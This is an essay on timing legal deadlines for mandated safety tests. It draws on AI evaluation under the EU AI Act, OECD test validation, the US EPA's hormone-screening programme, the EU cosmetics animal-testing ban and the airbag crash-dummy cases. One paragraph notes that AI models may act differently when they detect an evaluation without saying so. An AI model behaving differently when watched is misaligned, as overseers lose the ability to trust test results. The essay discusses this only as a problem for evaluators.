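# Setting deadlines for mandatory safety tests when the technology changes faster than the tests

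## What a mandated test needs before it can be enforced

A mandated evaluation is a safety test that a law or regulator requires, usually before a company may sell a product. Examples include crash tests for cars and toxicity tests for chemicals, and lawmakers have recently begun to demand something similar for artificial intelligence. Such a rule depends on somebody being able to carry out the test and trust the result. Often nobody can when the rule takes effect. In other cases the test works at first but stops working when the product changes and the test isn't updated.

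Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain, which leaves each developer to work it out. Some kinds of AI had no settled protocol. Sixteen days before the requirement took effect, the European Commission reported in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) that its AI Office had joined an international exercise on how to test agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that agent testing was so new that the exercise was mainly about method rather than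 the models' scores. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". A year after the EU requirement took effect, NIST was still collecting comments on a draft method for building evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

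An AI evaluation, at its simplest, is a set of tasks for a model plus a way of scoring its answers. This is roughly the definition in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI testing bodies from ten members. Safety evaluations add a chain of reasoning, which *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks into steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design safer proxy tasks for the harmful acts (such as a hacking puzzle on a sealed-off computer), and try hard to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, that triggers some action, such as holding back the release. The reasoning holds only if a model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the real one, and only if the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. Barnett and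 Thiergart thought that developers could not yet justify many such assumptions, especially for systems that act on their own.

An interpretability check examines a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and researchers try to find out what the patterns in those numbers represent. For example, they might look for a pattern that appears when the model takes a situation to be a test. Models can behave differently when they notice signs of an evaluation, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may have noticed without mentioning it. Researchers can't tell from the outputs alone whether this has happened. They might be able to tell from the internals, but someone would first have to show that they are interpreting them correctly.

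### The stages of a test

Chemical regulators have described in some detail how a test becomes fit for use in law, and their account applies fairly well to other products. The main text is the *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (2005), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose test guidelines many countries share. Work on it started in 1998, so agreeing on how to validate tests took seven years. The document defines validation as establishing that a test is reliable and relevant for a specific purpose. A reliable test gives the same result when repeated, in the same laboratory and in others. A relevant test measures or predicts the effect that people care about. A test can be reliable without being relevant, as a thermometer would be if used to look for broken legs.

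The regulator first has to state what harm the test should detect, in which products, and what decision will depend on the result. If the regulator gets this wrong, the test will measure the wrong thing even if every later stage goes perfectly. This step is awkward for AI evaluators because a capable model might cause harm in ways they never considered.

Somebody then builds a prototype and shows that it can detect the harm, giving one result for a known hazard and another for something known to be harmless. For harms that have not happened yet, a known hazard may be hard to find. Prototypes also fail because of ordinary technical faults. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, two models each made 790 attempts at one set of hacking puzzles inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. A keyword search found faults in the virtual machine in 13% of one model's failed attempts and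 40% of the other's. The puzzles could still be solved in other ways, but Seah and colleagues concluded that the scores may have understated what the models could do. Understated scores are dangerous in a safety test because they can make a model look safer than it is.

Next, the prototype has to give stable results within one laboratory. The OECD recommends a trial phase, called prevalidation, in which the developers refine the procedure and at least one outside laboratory tries it. Without this phase, regulators can waste a large multi-laboratory study on an unworkable method. Stable results are harder to get from language models because they give varying answers to the same question, even with the randomness setting at zero. An evaluator who runs each question only once can easily mistake noise for a difference in safety.

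Then several laboratories run the same test on the same samples, ideally without knowing which sample is which. The OECD warns from experience that tests that work well in the laboratory where they were developed may do worse elsewhere. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the same network under its earlier name, reported that in late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics questions and got results that differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore first got 89.9%, and if it had tested alone, it would have had no reason to look for a bug. After comparing code and transcripts, the three teams traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how much room it gave the model to reason. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%, against 96.4% for the Americans and 94.8% for the British.

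The next step is a standard protocol, detailed enough for a stranger to follow. In the same pilot, the three teams deliberately worded their instructions to the model differently on a reading-comprehension test, and the scores came out at 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. None of the teams had made a mistake, but the protocol hadn't specified the wording, which made a difference of about nine points. The OECD wants protocols to be public, but AI evaluators can only partly do this. A model that has trained on the questions may score higher than its ability warrants, so the questions or answers often have to stay private.

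To justify a pass mark, regulators need evidence that products on either side of it differ in real risk, and that it falls outside the range of scores different laboratories get for the same product. With a pass mark of 80 on that reading test, the model would have passed with the American team and failed with the other two. Regulators also need to establish what a negative result means. The OECD notes that some screening tests can identify active chemicals but cannot confirm that others are inactive, and many AI evaluations have the same limitation. Completing the hacking puzzle shows that a model is able to do it, but failing is only weak evidence that it isn't. A regulator who skips this stage will have test results but no defensible reason to block a product.

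The next step is to qualify the testers. They need competent staff, proper records and no stake in the outcome, or companies will seek out the lenient ones. The OECD also declines to write guidelines around a unique patented instrument, partly to prevent one firm from having a monopoly on the test. In AI, the tester is often another model that grades the answers, and it needs to be qualified too. In the joint exercise's fraud and data-leak tasks in Farsi, the two grading models' verdicts differed from those of human annotators in 22% and 27% of cases.

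For a test to be used routinely, there have to be enough qualified testers for every product the rule covers, at a price companies can afford. Otherwise even a good test creates a backlog, and the regulator has to choose between delaying safe products and allowing untested ones onto the market.

Finally, somebody has to revise or retire the test when it becomes outdated, since it will otherwise keep producing meaningless passes. The OECD suggests reviewing tests at intervals and whenever new findings warrant it. Revision is slow, with projects typically spending one to three years on the test guideline workplan after approval, according to ICAPO (2026), an animal-protection coalition that takes part in the OECD's programme. The OECD is also revising the 2005 guidance, and ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* promises clearer criteria for when a method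 is ready to enter validation, which could help anyone setting a legal deadline.

In practice, the stages of validation can overlap. The OECD describes validation as a continuum and allows laboratories to gather the different kinds of evidence in parallel, which saves time without skipping a stage.

### Test lag, rule lag and useful life

Three lengths of time decide whether a mandated evaluation can work. *Test lag* is the time from starting to develop a test to having one that people can rely on and carry out at the scale the rule needs. *Rule lag* is the time from the decision to require a test to the day the duty binds. *Useful life* is the period in which the test's result still tells safe from unsafe versions of the current technology. Here they are on one timeline, with invented numbers:

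```
Year             0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
Test lag         |========================|
Rule lag                   |=========|
Useful life                     |===================|
```

In a hypothetical case, development of a test starts in year 0 and produces a usable version in year 5. Legislators decide in year 2 to require the test, and the requirement takes effect in year 4, so for a year companies must run a test that nobody can run properly. The test's useful life runs from year 3, when the prototype first separates safe products from unsafe ones, to year 7, when the technology has moved on. The rule therefore works only from year 5 to year 7, after which companies must still run the test even though its results are worthless.

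The working period runs from the day the test is ready or the day the duty binds, whichever is later, to the end of the test's useful life. In the example, that is 7 − 5 = 2 years. Moving the duty from year 4 to year 5 would not reduce the protection the test provides, since nobody could run it properly before then, but moving it to year 7 would leave nothing to enforce. Validation also took up two of the test's four useful years, during which nobody could rely on it.

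For many chemicals, a slow test causes delay and little else, because the molecule will be the same thirty years later. AI is nearly the opposite case. El Filali and Bedar describe benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models, as going from impossible to saturated within months. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them.

### How tests and rules come apart

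Sometimes the required test does not yet exist, as when the US Congress ordered the screening of chemicals for hormone effects. Developing the test then takes research, and a later deadline can help if somebody uses the extra time to do it.

Sometimes a test exists but nobody can run it at scale for lack of testers, money and time. Studies of "human uplift" are a plausible AI example. They measure whether people do a task better with a model than with, say, an internet search, so each study needs human participants and a comparison group. More research into the method helps only if it reduces the testers, money or time each test needs.

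Sometimes a test exists and runs smoothly, but the product has outgrown it. The institutes in the 2024 pilot knew that their mathematics questions were probably saturated, but used them anyway because they wanted to practise working together. A regulator who wanted to rank models by risk could not have accepted that. El Filali and Bedar pass on advice from Ofir Press, who created a well-known programming benchmark, that the best models should score between about 0.1% and 10% on a new test, and that a test on which they start at 80% is already too easy to be useful. Postponing the duty to test makes this mismatch worse, because the test becomes more outdated during the delay.

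Legislators take a risk if they wait until the harms are clear and the tests are good, as David Collingridge explained in 1980. While a technology is still easy to control, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He proposed remedies, including keeping several options open and preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes.

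*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that the dilemma is real but milder than it sounds. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as through a known pollutant, so regulators can prepare before they understand the technology itself. Civil aviation and nuclear power lack that advantage, and the article attributes their good safety record partly to layers of backup and to the small number of competent organisations in charge. It counts diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hard cases. General-purpose AI seems to belong there, although the small number of companies at the frontier should make control easier.

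Legislators who act before the test is ready have to choose what kind of deadline to write. A fixed date makes the duty binding on a set day, whether or not the test is ready. The European Commission gave 2 August 2026 as the date for the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the supporting standards then ran late. An event-triggered deadline starts to run when something happens, such as the publication of a standard. A backstop date makes the duty apply by a set day even if that event has not happened. Without a backstop, a standards committee that never finishes can postpone the duty indefinitely.

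## Chemical safety: US hormone screening and the EU cosmetics ban

Chemical regulators have tried both open-ended waits and fixed deadlines. In 1996 the US Congress required hormone testing of pesticides before anyone had developed the test. Companies did not have to run it until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had it ready, which took 13 years. In 2003 the EU set dates by which companies would have to stop testing cosmetics on animals. It kept to the last date, in 2013, although an expert panel had found that replacements for several of the tests were far from ready.

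### The American hormone screen

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that mimic, block or interfere with hormones. By the mid-1990s scientists had linked some of them to reproductive and developmental damage in fish and other wildlife. In August 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which requires EPA to screen all pesticide chemicals for effects in people similar to those of natural oestrogen, using "appropriate validated test systems and other scientifically relevant information". When the Act passed, nobody had validated the assays (laboratory tests) that EPA later used, according to *Failure to Launch*, a critical history of the screening programme (Maffini and Vandenberg, 2022).

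Congress gave EPA two years to develop the screen, three to put it into effect and four to report back, according to EPA's report to Congress of August 2000. But the Act contains no date by which any particular chemical must have a result, and pesticides already on the market stayed there in the meantime. In *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023), EPA maintained that it had met the August 1999 implementation deadline because it began implementing the programme after publishing a notice in 1998, and the law doesn't specify when implementation ends.

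EPA set up an advisory committee in October 1996, with members from industry, government, environmental and health groups, and universities. The law required screening only for oestrogen-like effects in humans, but the committee's August 1998 report recommended adding androgens (male hormones), thyroid hormones and wildlife. It also proposed two tiers of testing. Tier 1 tests whether a chemical can interact with these hormone systems. Chemicals that show signs of doing so go on to Tier 2, which uses longer and more expensive studies to measure what harm results and at what dose. EPA accepted these recommendations, so it had more tests to validate. The wider scope may not have added much delay, though, because one of the last Tier 1 tests to be ready was a test for oestrogen.

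In August 1999 the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council and several other parties sued EPA for missing the deadline. In a January 2001 settlement, EPA promised its best efforts to publish a first list of chemicals by the end of 2002, to validate nearly all of Tier 1 and start using it by the end of 2003, and to finish validating Tier 2 by the end of 2005. Maffini and Vandenberg record that EPA missed all of these dates. The intervals below follow from EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024), the court documents and the agency's later notices.

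| Step | Date | Since previous step | Since the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the Act | Aug 1996 | – | – |
| EPA forms the advisory committee | Oct 1996 | 2 months | 2 months |
| EPA outlines the programme | Aug 1998 | 1 year 10 months | 2 years |
| Environmental groups sue | Aug 1999 | 1 year | 3 years |
| EPA settles the lawsuit | Jan 2001 | 1 year 5 months | 4 years 5 months |
| EPA issues the first test orders | Oct 2009 | 8 years 9 months | 13 years 2 months |
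| EPA publishes results for 52 chemicals | June 2015 | 5 years 8 months | 18 years 10 months |
| EPA publishes a plan to rebuild the programme | Oct 2023 | 8 years 4 months | 27 years 2 months |
| EPA starts sending new demands for data | Sept 2024 | 11 months | 28 years 1 month |

### Ten years of validation

EPA's validation process had much the same stages as the OECD's. The agency expected refining a test in one laboratory and trying it in several to take at most a year each. Both stages took far longer, according to *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (2011), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General. A senior EPA official told a House subcommittee in 2010 that validating Tier 1 had taken ten years.

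The oestrogen receptor binding test is the best documented example. Laboratory staff mix a chemical with oestrogen receptors from rat uterus tissue and measure whether it takes the place of natural oestrogen. EPA hoped to validate the test from existing data and published studies, but an expert panel judged the data insufficient and recommended a new study in several laboratories. The study began in August 2002, and EPA expected to complete peer review by October 2004. Some laboratories then failed to produce reasonable results, equipment broke down and contract problems arose. The test was ready in April 2009, four and a half years later than planned.

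Other tests were delayed less. Peer review finished two and a half years behind EPA's 2003 schedule for the Hershberger assay, a rat test for androgen effects, and about three years behind it for the tests on fish reproduction and on rats going through puberty. EPA dropped one candidate test, which used sliced testes, after its advisers recommended stopping, and another because a trial showed it was too complex and slow for screening. It also abandoned a frog thyroid test in 2003 and had to develop a different amphibian test as a replacement.

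Of the eleven Tier 1 tests that remained, EPA developed six itself and five with the OECD, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2009). One of the five came from Japan. It uses human cells to detect chemicals that switch on the oestrogen receptor, and the OECD approved it in 2009 as its first non-animal test for endocrine disruption, according to *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* by the animal-rights group PETA.

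Poor management caused some of the delay before 2009. EPA had trouble hiring contractors, and some of those it hired couldn't do the work. One manager admitted that the programme hadn't understood how much time and money validation needed until years after EPA signed the settlement. Even then, EPA didn't draw up a realistic schedule. It sent the Natural Resources Defense Council 11 updates that each made the oestrogen binding test seem nearly finished, but nine of them moved the completion date back by a few months to a year.

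Not every missed date delayed the programme. EPA published its draft list of chemicals four and a half years late, but managers told the Inspector General that this made no difference, because screening couldn't start until the tests were ready. In 2004 they had decided to hold the list back until a year before validation was due to end. This seems like sensible scheduling to me, and it means that adding up the missed dates would exaggerate the delay.

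### Results for 52 chemicals, then a stall

Starting in October 2009, EPA ordered the makers and importers of 67 chemicals to run the Tier 1 tests and submit the data within two years, but it had no final criteria for interpreting the results. The Inspector General warned in 2011 that choosing criteria after seeing the data invites accusations of bias. The same audit found that, 14 years after the Act, the programme had not determined whether a single chemical was a potential endocrine disruptor. The programme also had no management plan and had not settled how many chemicals to screen. The advisory committee had estimated 62,000 in 1998. An EPA official put the number at about 40,000 in 2010, but a programme manager didn't know where that figure came from.

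EPA finished its criteria later in 2011 and published results for 52 chemicals in June 2015. Companies had withdrawn or discontinued the other 15. PETA reports that 20 of the 52 showed no evidence of interacting with the hormone systems, that EPA already had enough information to conclude that 14 others posed no risk, and that the agency recommended further testing for the remaining 18.

Most of that testing never took place. *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021), a report by the Inspector General, found that EPA had ordered Tier 2 studies on human health for only two pesticides and had ordered no wildlife studies. EPA had issued final guidelines for the fish, amphibian and bird tests in August 2015, two months after recommending the studies, so a lack of test methods can't explain the missing wildlife studies. EPA had also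 sent no Tier 1 orders for its second list of 109 chemicals, although Congress had directed it to issue 25 a year. Congress was still funding the programme, but one employee reported that previous leaders had told staff to treat it as if it no longer had a budget. In 2021 the programme had $7.5 million and about four full-time staff, and budget officials thought the money could pay for at least seven.

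The bias problem also recurred. EPA's managers set aside the published criteria and re-examined the data for the 17 pesticides with recommended wildlife studies, using a new approach that had not gone through public comment. They concluded in a draft that none of the 17 needed the studies. They did not re-examine the other 35 chemicals, which had no recommended wildlife studies, so the new approach could only reduce the number of studies.

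Meanwhile the number of registered pesticides grew from about 890 in 1999 to 1,315 in 2020, an increase of about eight for each of the 52 chemicals EPA had screened. Other rules gave people some protection. By September 2009 EPA had regulated 79 of 1,095 pesticides because of hormonal effects found in its ordinary safety reviews, not in the screening programme.

### Science or management?

Maffini and Vandenberg blame the lack of a strategic plan and misplaced expectations about the tests. EPA's explanation has changed. In 2011 it told the Inspector General that the most important cause was the unpredictability of validation, and that it had worked at least as fast as comparable programmes. In 2021 it conceded that earlier leaders had tried not to implement the programme fully, but it rejected the finding that it had made no meaningful progress, citing evidence that included receptor data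 on about 500 pesticide chemicals. EPA (2025) cited a lack of quick and cheap methods, little support for staff from leadership, and presidents' repeated proposals to eliminate the programme's budget. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024), written by former EPA staff, adds that choosing chemicals, demanding data and reviewing it had overwhelmed the programme's resources.

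These explanations mostly fit different periods. Validation explains most of the 13 years before the first test orders, though better contracting and an honest schedule would have shortened that period. Companies and EPA then spent nearly six years running the tests and reviewing the results. The delay from June 2015 to September 2024 was mainly a failure of management, because EPA had validated tests and a list of chemicals but barely used them. It lasted nine years and three months, a third of the time between the Act and the new data demands.

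EPA's one good defence of those nine years is that it was developing better tests. In June 2015 it published partial oestrogen results for more than 1,800 chemicals, using automated cell tests and a computer model. Two such models can now replace four of the eleven Tier 1 tests. They are far faster and use no animals, but EPA has no equivalent yet for thyroid effects, and the Environmental Protection Network expects these to get less attention until it does. Waiting for better tests can delay testing indefinitely, and in 2011 the Inspector General had already advised EPA to keep using its validated tests until the new ones were ready.

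A second lawsuit, filed by farmworker and environmental groups in December 2022, got the programme moving again. Ten months later, EPA published its plan to rebuild the programme, which relies heavily on data the agency already had. Soon after 1998, EPA had begun requiring makers of new conventional pesticides to submit an updated reproduction study in rats. It now accepts this study as meeting the Tier 2 requirement for oestrogen and androgen effects in humans. EPA had therefore held the necessary data on many pesticides for years without reaching the conclusion the law requires.

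The plan also named 30 high-priority pesticides with missing data. EPA planned to demand the data in spring 2024 but sent demands for 24 of them between September and November. A final settlement followed in December. The Center for Food Safety's *Victory! EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine-Disrupting Harms of Pesticides* (2024), an account from the plaintiffs' side, reports that EPA agreed to assess 86 pesticides over ten years. For the lower-priority groups, EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* lists one data demand as of 31 March 2026, for the fungicide tolclofos-methyl. In August 2026, thirty years after the Act, EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)* page still had the heading "Rebuilding".

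### The EU sets a date and keeps it

The EU began with a movable deadline for cosmetics. A 1993 directive banned the sale of cosmetics with animal-tested ingredients starting in 1998, but allowed the European Commission to postpone the ban if replacement tests weren't ready. The Commission postponed it twice, to 2000 and then to 2002.

Directive 2003/15/EC put fixed dates in its place. Companies had to stop testing finished cosmetics on animals in the EU in September 2004, and ingredients in March 2009. A separate ban on selling animal-tested cosmetics applied wherever the tests were done, so that companies couldn't avoid the rules by moving their laboratories abroad. It took effect in March 2009 for most kinds of test and in March 2013 for those that looked hardest to replace: tests for repeated-dose toxicity (harm from long exposure, a category that included skin allergy and cancer), reproductive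 toxicity, and toxicokinetics (how a body absorbs, distributes and gets rid of a substance). The dates applied whether or not replacements existed, and only new legislation could move them.

Two years before the final deadline of 2013, the Commission had a panel of scientists review the alternatives to animal tests. Adler, Basketter and colleagues (2011) expected none of the five areas to be ready in time, according to *Alternative (Non-Animal) Methods for Cosmetics Testing*. They expected a full replacement for skin allergy tests in 2017–2019. For toxicokinetics, they thought the missing models of lung absorption and excretion might arrive in 2015–2017, with a complete replacement later still. They couldn't estimate a date for repeated-dose toxicity, cancer or reproductive toxicity.

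In March 2013 the Commission decided against postponing the ban or allowing exemptions for especially valuable new ingredients. It argued that the deadlines had sped up work on alternatives and that weakening them would remove that pressure. It had also put about €238 million into research on alternatives between 2007 and 2011.

The EU could keep its deadline because it was withdrawing an old test, and the law's requirement that cosmetics be safe did not depend on any one replacement. Companies could go on using ingredients with animal data from before the cut-off. For a new ingredient, they had to argue that it was safe based on similar chemicals, cell tests or very low exposure. The lack of replacement tests therefore mostly affected new ingredients, whereas in the American programme pesticides stayed on sale while nobody knew their hormonal effects.

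### How a replacement test reached the OECD

Replacements for animal tests have made the most progress in skin allergy. A chemical can cause a skin allergy only if it binds to proteins in the skin. The direct peptide reactivity assay imitates this step in a test tube. Staff mix the chemical with short pieces of protein, wait a day, and measure how much of the protein has reacted. Scientists at Procter & Gamble described the method in 2004. To validate it, several laboratories tested the same chemicals without knowing what they were, and reviewers compared the laboratories' results with each other and with existing data on which chemicals cause allergies. The EU's reference laboratory for alternatives to animal testing recommended the assay in 2013.

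Adoption by the OECD is a further step, in which a member country or the Commission proposes a guideline, national experts comment on the drafts, and the countries' coordinators must agree by consensus. After adoption, a company can run the test once and submit the results in every participating country, under an agreement called Mutual Acceptance of Data. The OECD adopted the peptide assay in February 2015, about 11 years after its first publication. At the same time, it adopted KeratinoSens, a cell test for a later step in the allergic reaction, which scientists had first described only about five years earlier.

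Neither test could replace the animal test on its own, because each covers only one step. In June 2021 the OECD adopted Guideline 497, which sets out fixed rules for combining several such tests. One rule takes the majority result of three tests. The guideline came eight years after the ban and two years after the latest date Adler and colleagues had given. The deadline may well have brought money and attention to the easier problems, but the harder ones, repeated-dose and reproductive toxicity, still had no full replacement a decade after the ban.

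### Animal tests under another law

The main court challenge to the marketing ban failed in 2016. The EU Court of Justice ruled that companies could not rely on new animal tests done abroad to show that a cosmetic was safe for sale in the EU, even if another country's cosmetics law had required those tests.

But most cosmetic ingredients also fall under REACH, the EU's general chemicals law, which can require animal data to protect workers and the environment. The German company Symrise objected when the European Chemicals Agency demanded such tests for two sunscreen ingredients used only in cosmetics. The EU's General Court sided with the agency in November 2023. *Continuing Animal Tests on Cosmetic Ingredients for REACH in the EU* (Knight et al., 2021) identified 419 chemicals in the REACH registration files with cosmetics as their only reported use. Companies had carried out new animal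 tests on 63 of them after the bans took effect.

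## Airbags and the crash dummy that a court rejected

EPA waited until its hormone tests were ready before requiring them, but American car regulators required a crash test before it was ready. In 1970 they made automatic crash protection compulsory from 1973 and specified a crash dummy for the test, although they admitted that its readings might not be reproducible. Car makers sued, and in December 1972 a federal appeals court rejected the dummy. The regulators had a better one within eight months, but airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until September 1997.

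### A rule written around the airbag

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets the US Department of Transportation set safety standards for new cars. Each standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 began in 1967 as a requirement to fit seat belts, but few people wore them. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, the ruling on the car makers' lawsuit, Judge Peck (1972) put use at 20 to 30% for lap belts and 1 to 5% for lap and shoulder belts together.

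NHTSA therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. The main candidate was the airbag, which inflates and deflates in under half a second. In July 1969 NHTSA proposed putting airbags in new cars by January 1972. Its final rule of November 1970 set a deadline of July 1973 for front seats, and by February 1972 it had moved the deadline for full passive protection to August 1975. For the two years before that, carmakers could instead fit seat belts with an ignition interlock, which stops the engine from starting until everyone in front has buckled up.

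Without mentioning airbags, the rule set limits on the readings from instruments inside a dummy when the car hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles an hour. Chest deceleration could not exceed 60 g (60 times the acceleration of gravity) except for very brief peaks, and the load on the upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds. A head injury score, calculated from the strength and duration of the deceleration, had to stay below about 1,000.

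NHTSA took the dummy from J963, a specification that the Society of Automotive Engineers had published in 1968. In 1971 the society's dummy subcommittee warned that J963 was meant to describe a research tool and could serve only as a guide. NHTSA kept it because it was the most complete specification available.

### What "objective" meant

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers argued that NHTSA could not require technology that was still under development. The court disagreed, because Congress had passed the Act to push the industry into developing safer cars and had rejected the industry's request to tie standards to devices that were available or soon would be. A rule could lawfully require the industry to develop new technology as long as it did not require the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. (Congress took a similar approach to exhaust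 fumes in the 1970 Clean Air Act.) The makers also argued that belts protected people better than airbags, but the court left the choice between them to NHTSA.

The carmakers won their challenge to the dummy. Judge Peck held that a test is objective if it gives identical results under identical conditions, a rational procedure can show decisively whether a car complies, and the outcome depends on instrument readings rather than people's opinions. He took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety, which defended the rule in court but had criticised the dummy when NHTSA first proposed it.

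J963 allowed the dummy's neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. The chest could also vary enough to produce widely different decelerations. J963 didn't specify how thick the covering of the head should be or how it should respond to a blow. Two laboratories could therefore each build a dummy that met the specification and get different readings from identical crashes.

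Suppose a car maker's dummy records a passing 56 g in the chest, but NHTSA's dummy records a failing 64 g in the same model (the numbers are invented). The maker has followed the rule, but its cars could still be found illegal. The Act allowed penalties of up to $1,000 per car, up to a total of $400,000, and a court could also stop sales. Repeating the test wouldn't help the maker, because its own dummy would keep giving about the same reading. It could design the car to score far below the limit, but without knowing how much dummies varied, it couldn't tell how far below was enough.

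NHTSA had promised not to count its own failing result against a maker that had tested properly and passed, if it concluded that differences between the dummies explained the failure. Peck called this assurance "illusory" because it still depended on officials' judgement. He also thought NHTSA's promise of a better specification later was plainly inadequate. In his view, the government could not require car makers to invent a safety device and the instrument for measuring it at the same time, though it could require them to invent the device.

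The court rejected the dummy and told NHTSA to delay the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued an objective specification. In effect, this replaced a fixed deadline with one that depended on when NHTSA issued the specification, with no latest possible date.

Judge William Miller, dissenting, warned that this would postpone airbags indefinitely. He thought only the injury limits had to be objective, and that they were, since anyone could measure a deceleration against 60 g. In his view, NHTSA could finish the dummy later, as long as carmakers got the full specification a reasonable time before the deadline. He also saw no reason why the industry shouldn't help develop it, since test methods improve only when new technology requires them. Miller was partly right about timing, because the August 1975 deadline was still more than two and a half years away.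 But engineers need to measure an airbag while they are designing it, so a dummy that arrived shortly before the deadline would have been of little use to them.

The court considered only whether the dummy gave repeatable readings, and Peck found the test unreliable, in the OECD's sense of the word. The carmakers had also complained that the dummy predicted human injuries poorly, but he didn't rule on that question, which the OECD calls relevance.

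### The replacement dummy

NHTSA could replace the dummy quickly because much of the work had already begun. *Every possible avenue for human safety has been addressed by this company*, a history by the dummy manufacturer Humanetics, dates the first dummies made specifically for the car industry to 1966. General Motors combined parts from two manufacturers into the Hybrid I in 1971, and the Hybrid II followed in 1973 with NHTSA's sponsorship. NHTSA wrote the Hybrid II into federal regulations on 1 August 1973, just under eight months after the ruling. Counting from 1966, the test lag was about seven years.

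Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, in *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, describe what NHTSA has required of new dummies since the ruling. Its staff take several dummies apart and check them against the drawings, which must be free for anyone to use. They then hit the dummies repeatedly under controlled conditions and calculate how much the readings vary:

```
coefficient of variation = (standard deviation ÷ mean) × 100%
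```

NHTSA has traditionally rated variation of up to 5% as excellent and anything above 10% as unacceptable. This standard is more practical than Peck's definition because no physical test gives identical results. Car makers can also use it to work out how much margin they need. If a car averages 54 g against the limit of 60 g and its readings follow a bell curve, it would exceed the limit in about one test in 76 with 5% variation and about one in eight with 10%.

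According to a notice in the Federal Register (1995), NHTSA allowed the more lifelike Hybrid III as an alternative to the Hybrid II in 1986, after General Motors petitioned for it, and made it the only permitted dummy for the Standard 208 test from September 1997. Car makers could therefore use the Hybrid II for 24 years, while cars changed a great deal and the human body stayed the same.

The Hybrid II gave repeatable readings, but it represented an average-sized man, so tests with it did not cover smaller people. By the 1990s airbags were killing some children and small adults who sat too close to them. In 1997 NHTSA amended the standard in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* so that carmakers could quickly install less forceful airbags. *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) added a dummy representing a small woman.

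### Twenty years of reversals

By 1973 NHTSA had a usable dummy and could have set a new date, but the interlock was already causing trouble. Judge Peck (1973), in *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, had kept the interlock requirement in force because inspectors could check the belts under an older standard that didn't use the dummy. Drivers hated the interlock, and in 1974 Congress banned such devices and gave itself the power to veto future passive restraint rules.

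In December 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive restraint requirement. He found the technology feasible but expected the public to resist it, so he proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, disagreed and issued a new requirement within months. Some opponents challenged it because they thought the evidence was too weak, while the consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected that the four-year wait was too long. Judge Wright (1979) upheld the requirement in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*. By then NHTSA had run more than 2,000 airbag crash tests and estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 9,000 deaths a year.

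The next administration took office in 1981, when the car industry was in financial difficulty. It delayed the rule by a year and then, in October, rescinded it. Judge Mikva, in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, the appeals court ruling against the rescission, noted that the rule had been ten months from taking effect. NHTSA said that carmakers now planned to put automatic seat belts in about 99% of new cars, and that owners could easily detach most of them permanently. It doubted that the safety benefit would justify a cost of about $1 billion.

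The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in June 1983. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.*, Justice White (1983) pointed out that NHTSA still considered airbags effective, so if detachable belts were the problem, it should at least have considered requiring airbags. All nine justices agreed on this, but four thought NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts, and added that a new administration may weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one. White also noted that NHTSA could have suspended or postponed the rule while it studied an airbag requirement.

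The rescission delayed the requirement by more than the time spent in litigation. In October 1982 NHTSA told the appeals court that, according to the manufacturers, they could not practicably comply before September 1985, three years after the first compliance date in the rescinded rule.

The department issued another passive restraint rule in 1984. According to a Department of Justice brief, it took effect in stages over four years, starting in September 1986. Carmakers could still choose automatic belts instead of airbags. Congress required airbags in the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991, with final deadlines of September 1997 for cars and September 1998 for light trucks.

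| Step | Year | Date for passive protection |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA proposes airbags | 1969 | Jan 1972 |
| NHTSA issues the final rule | 1970 | July 1973, front seats |
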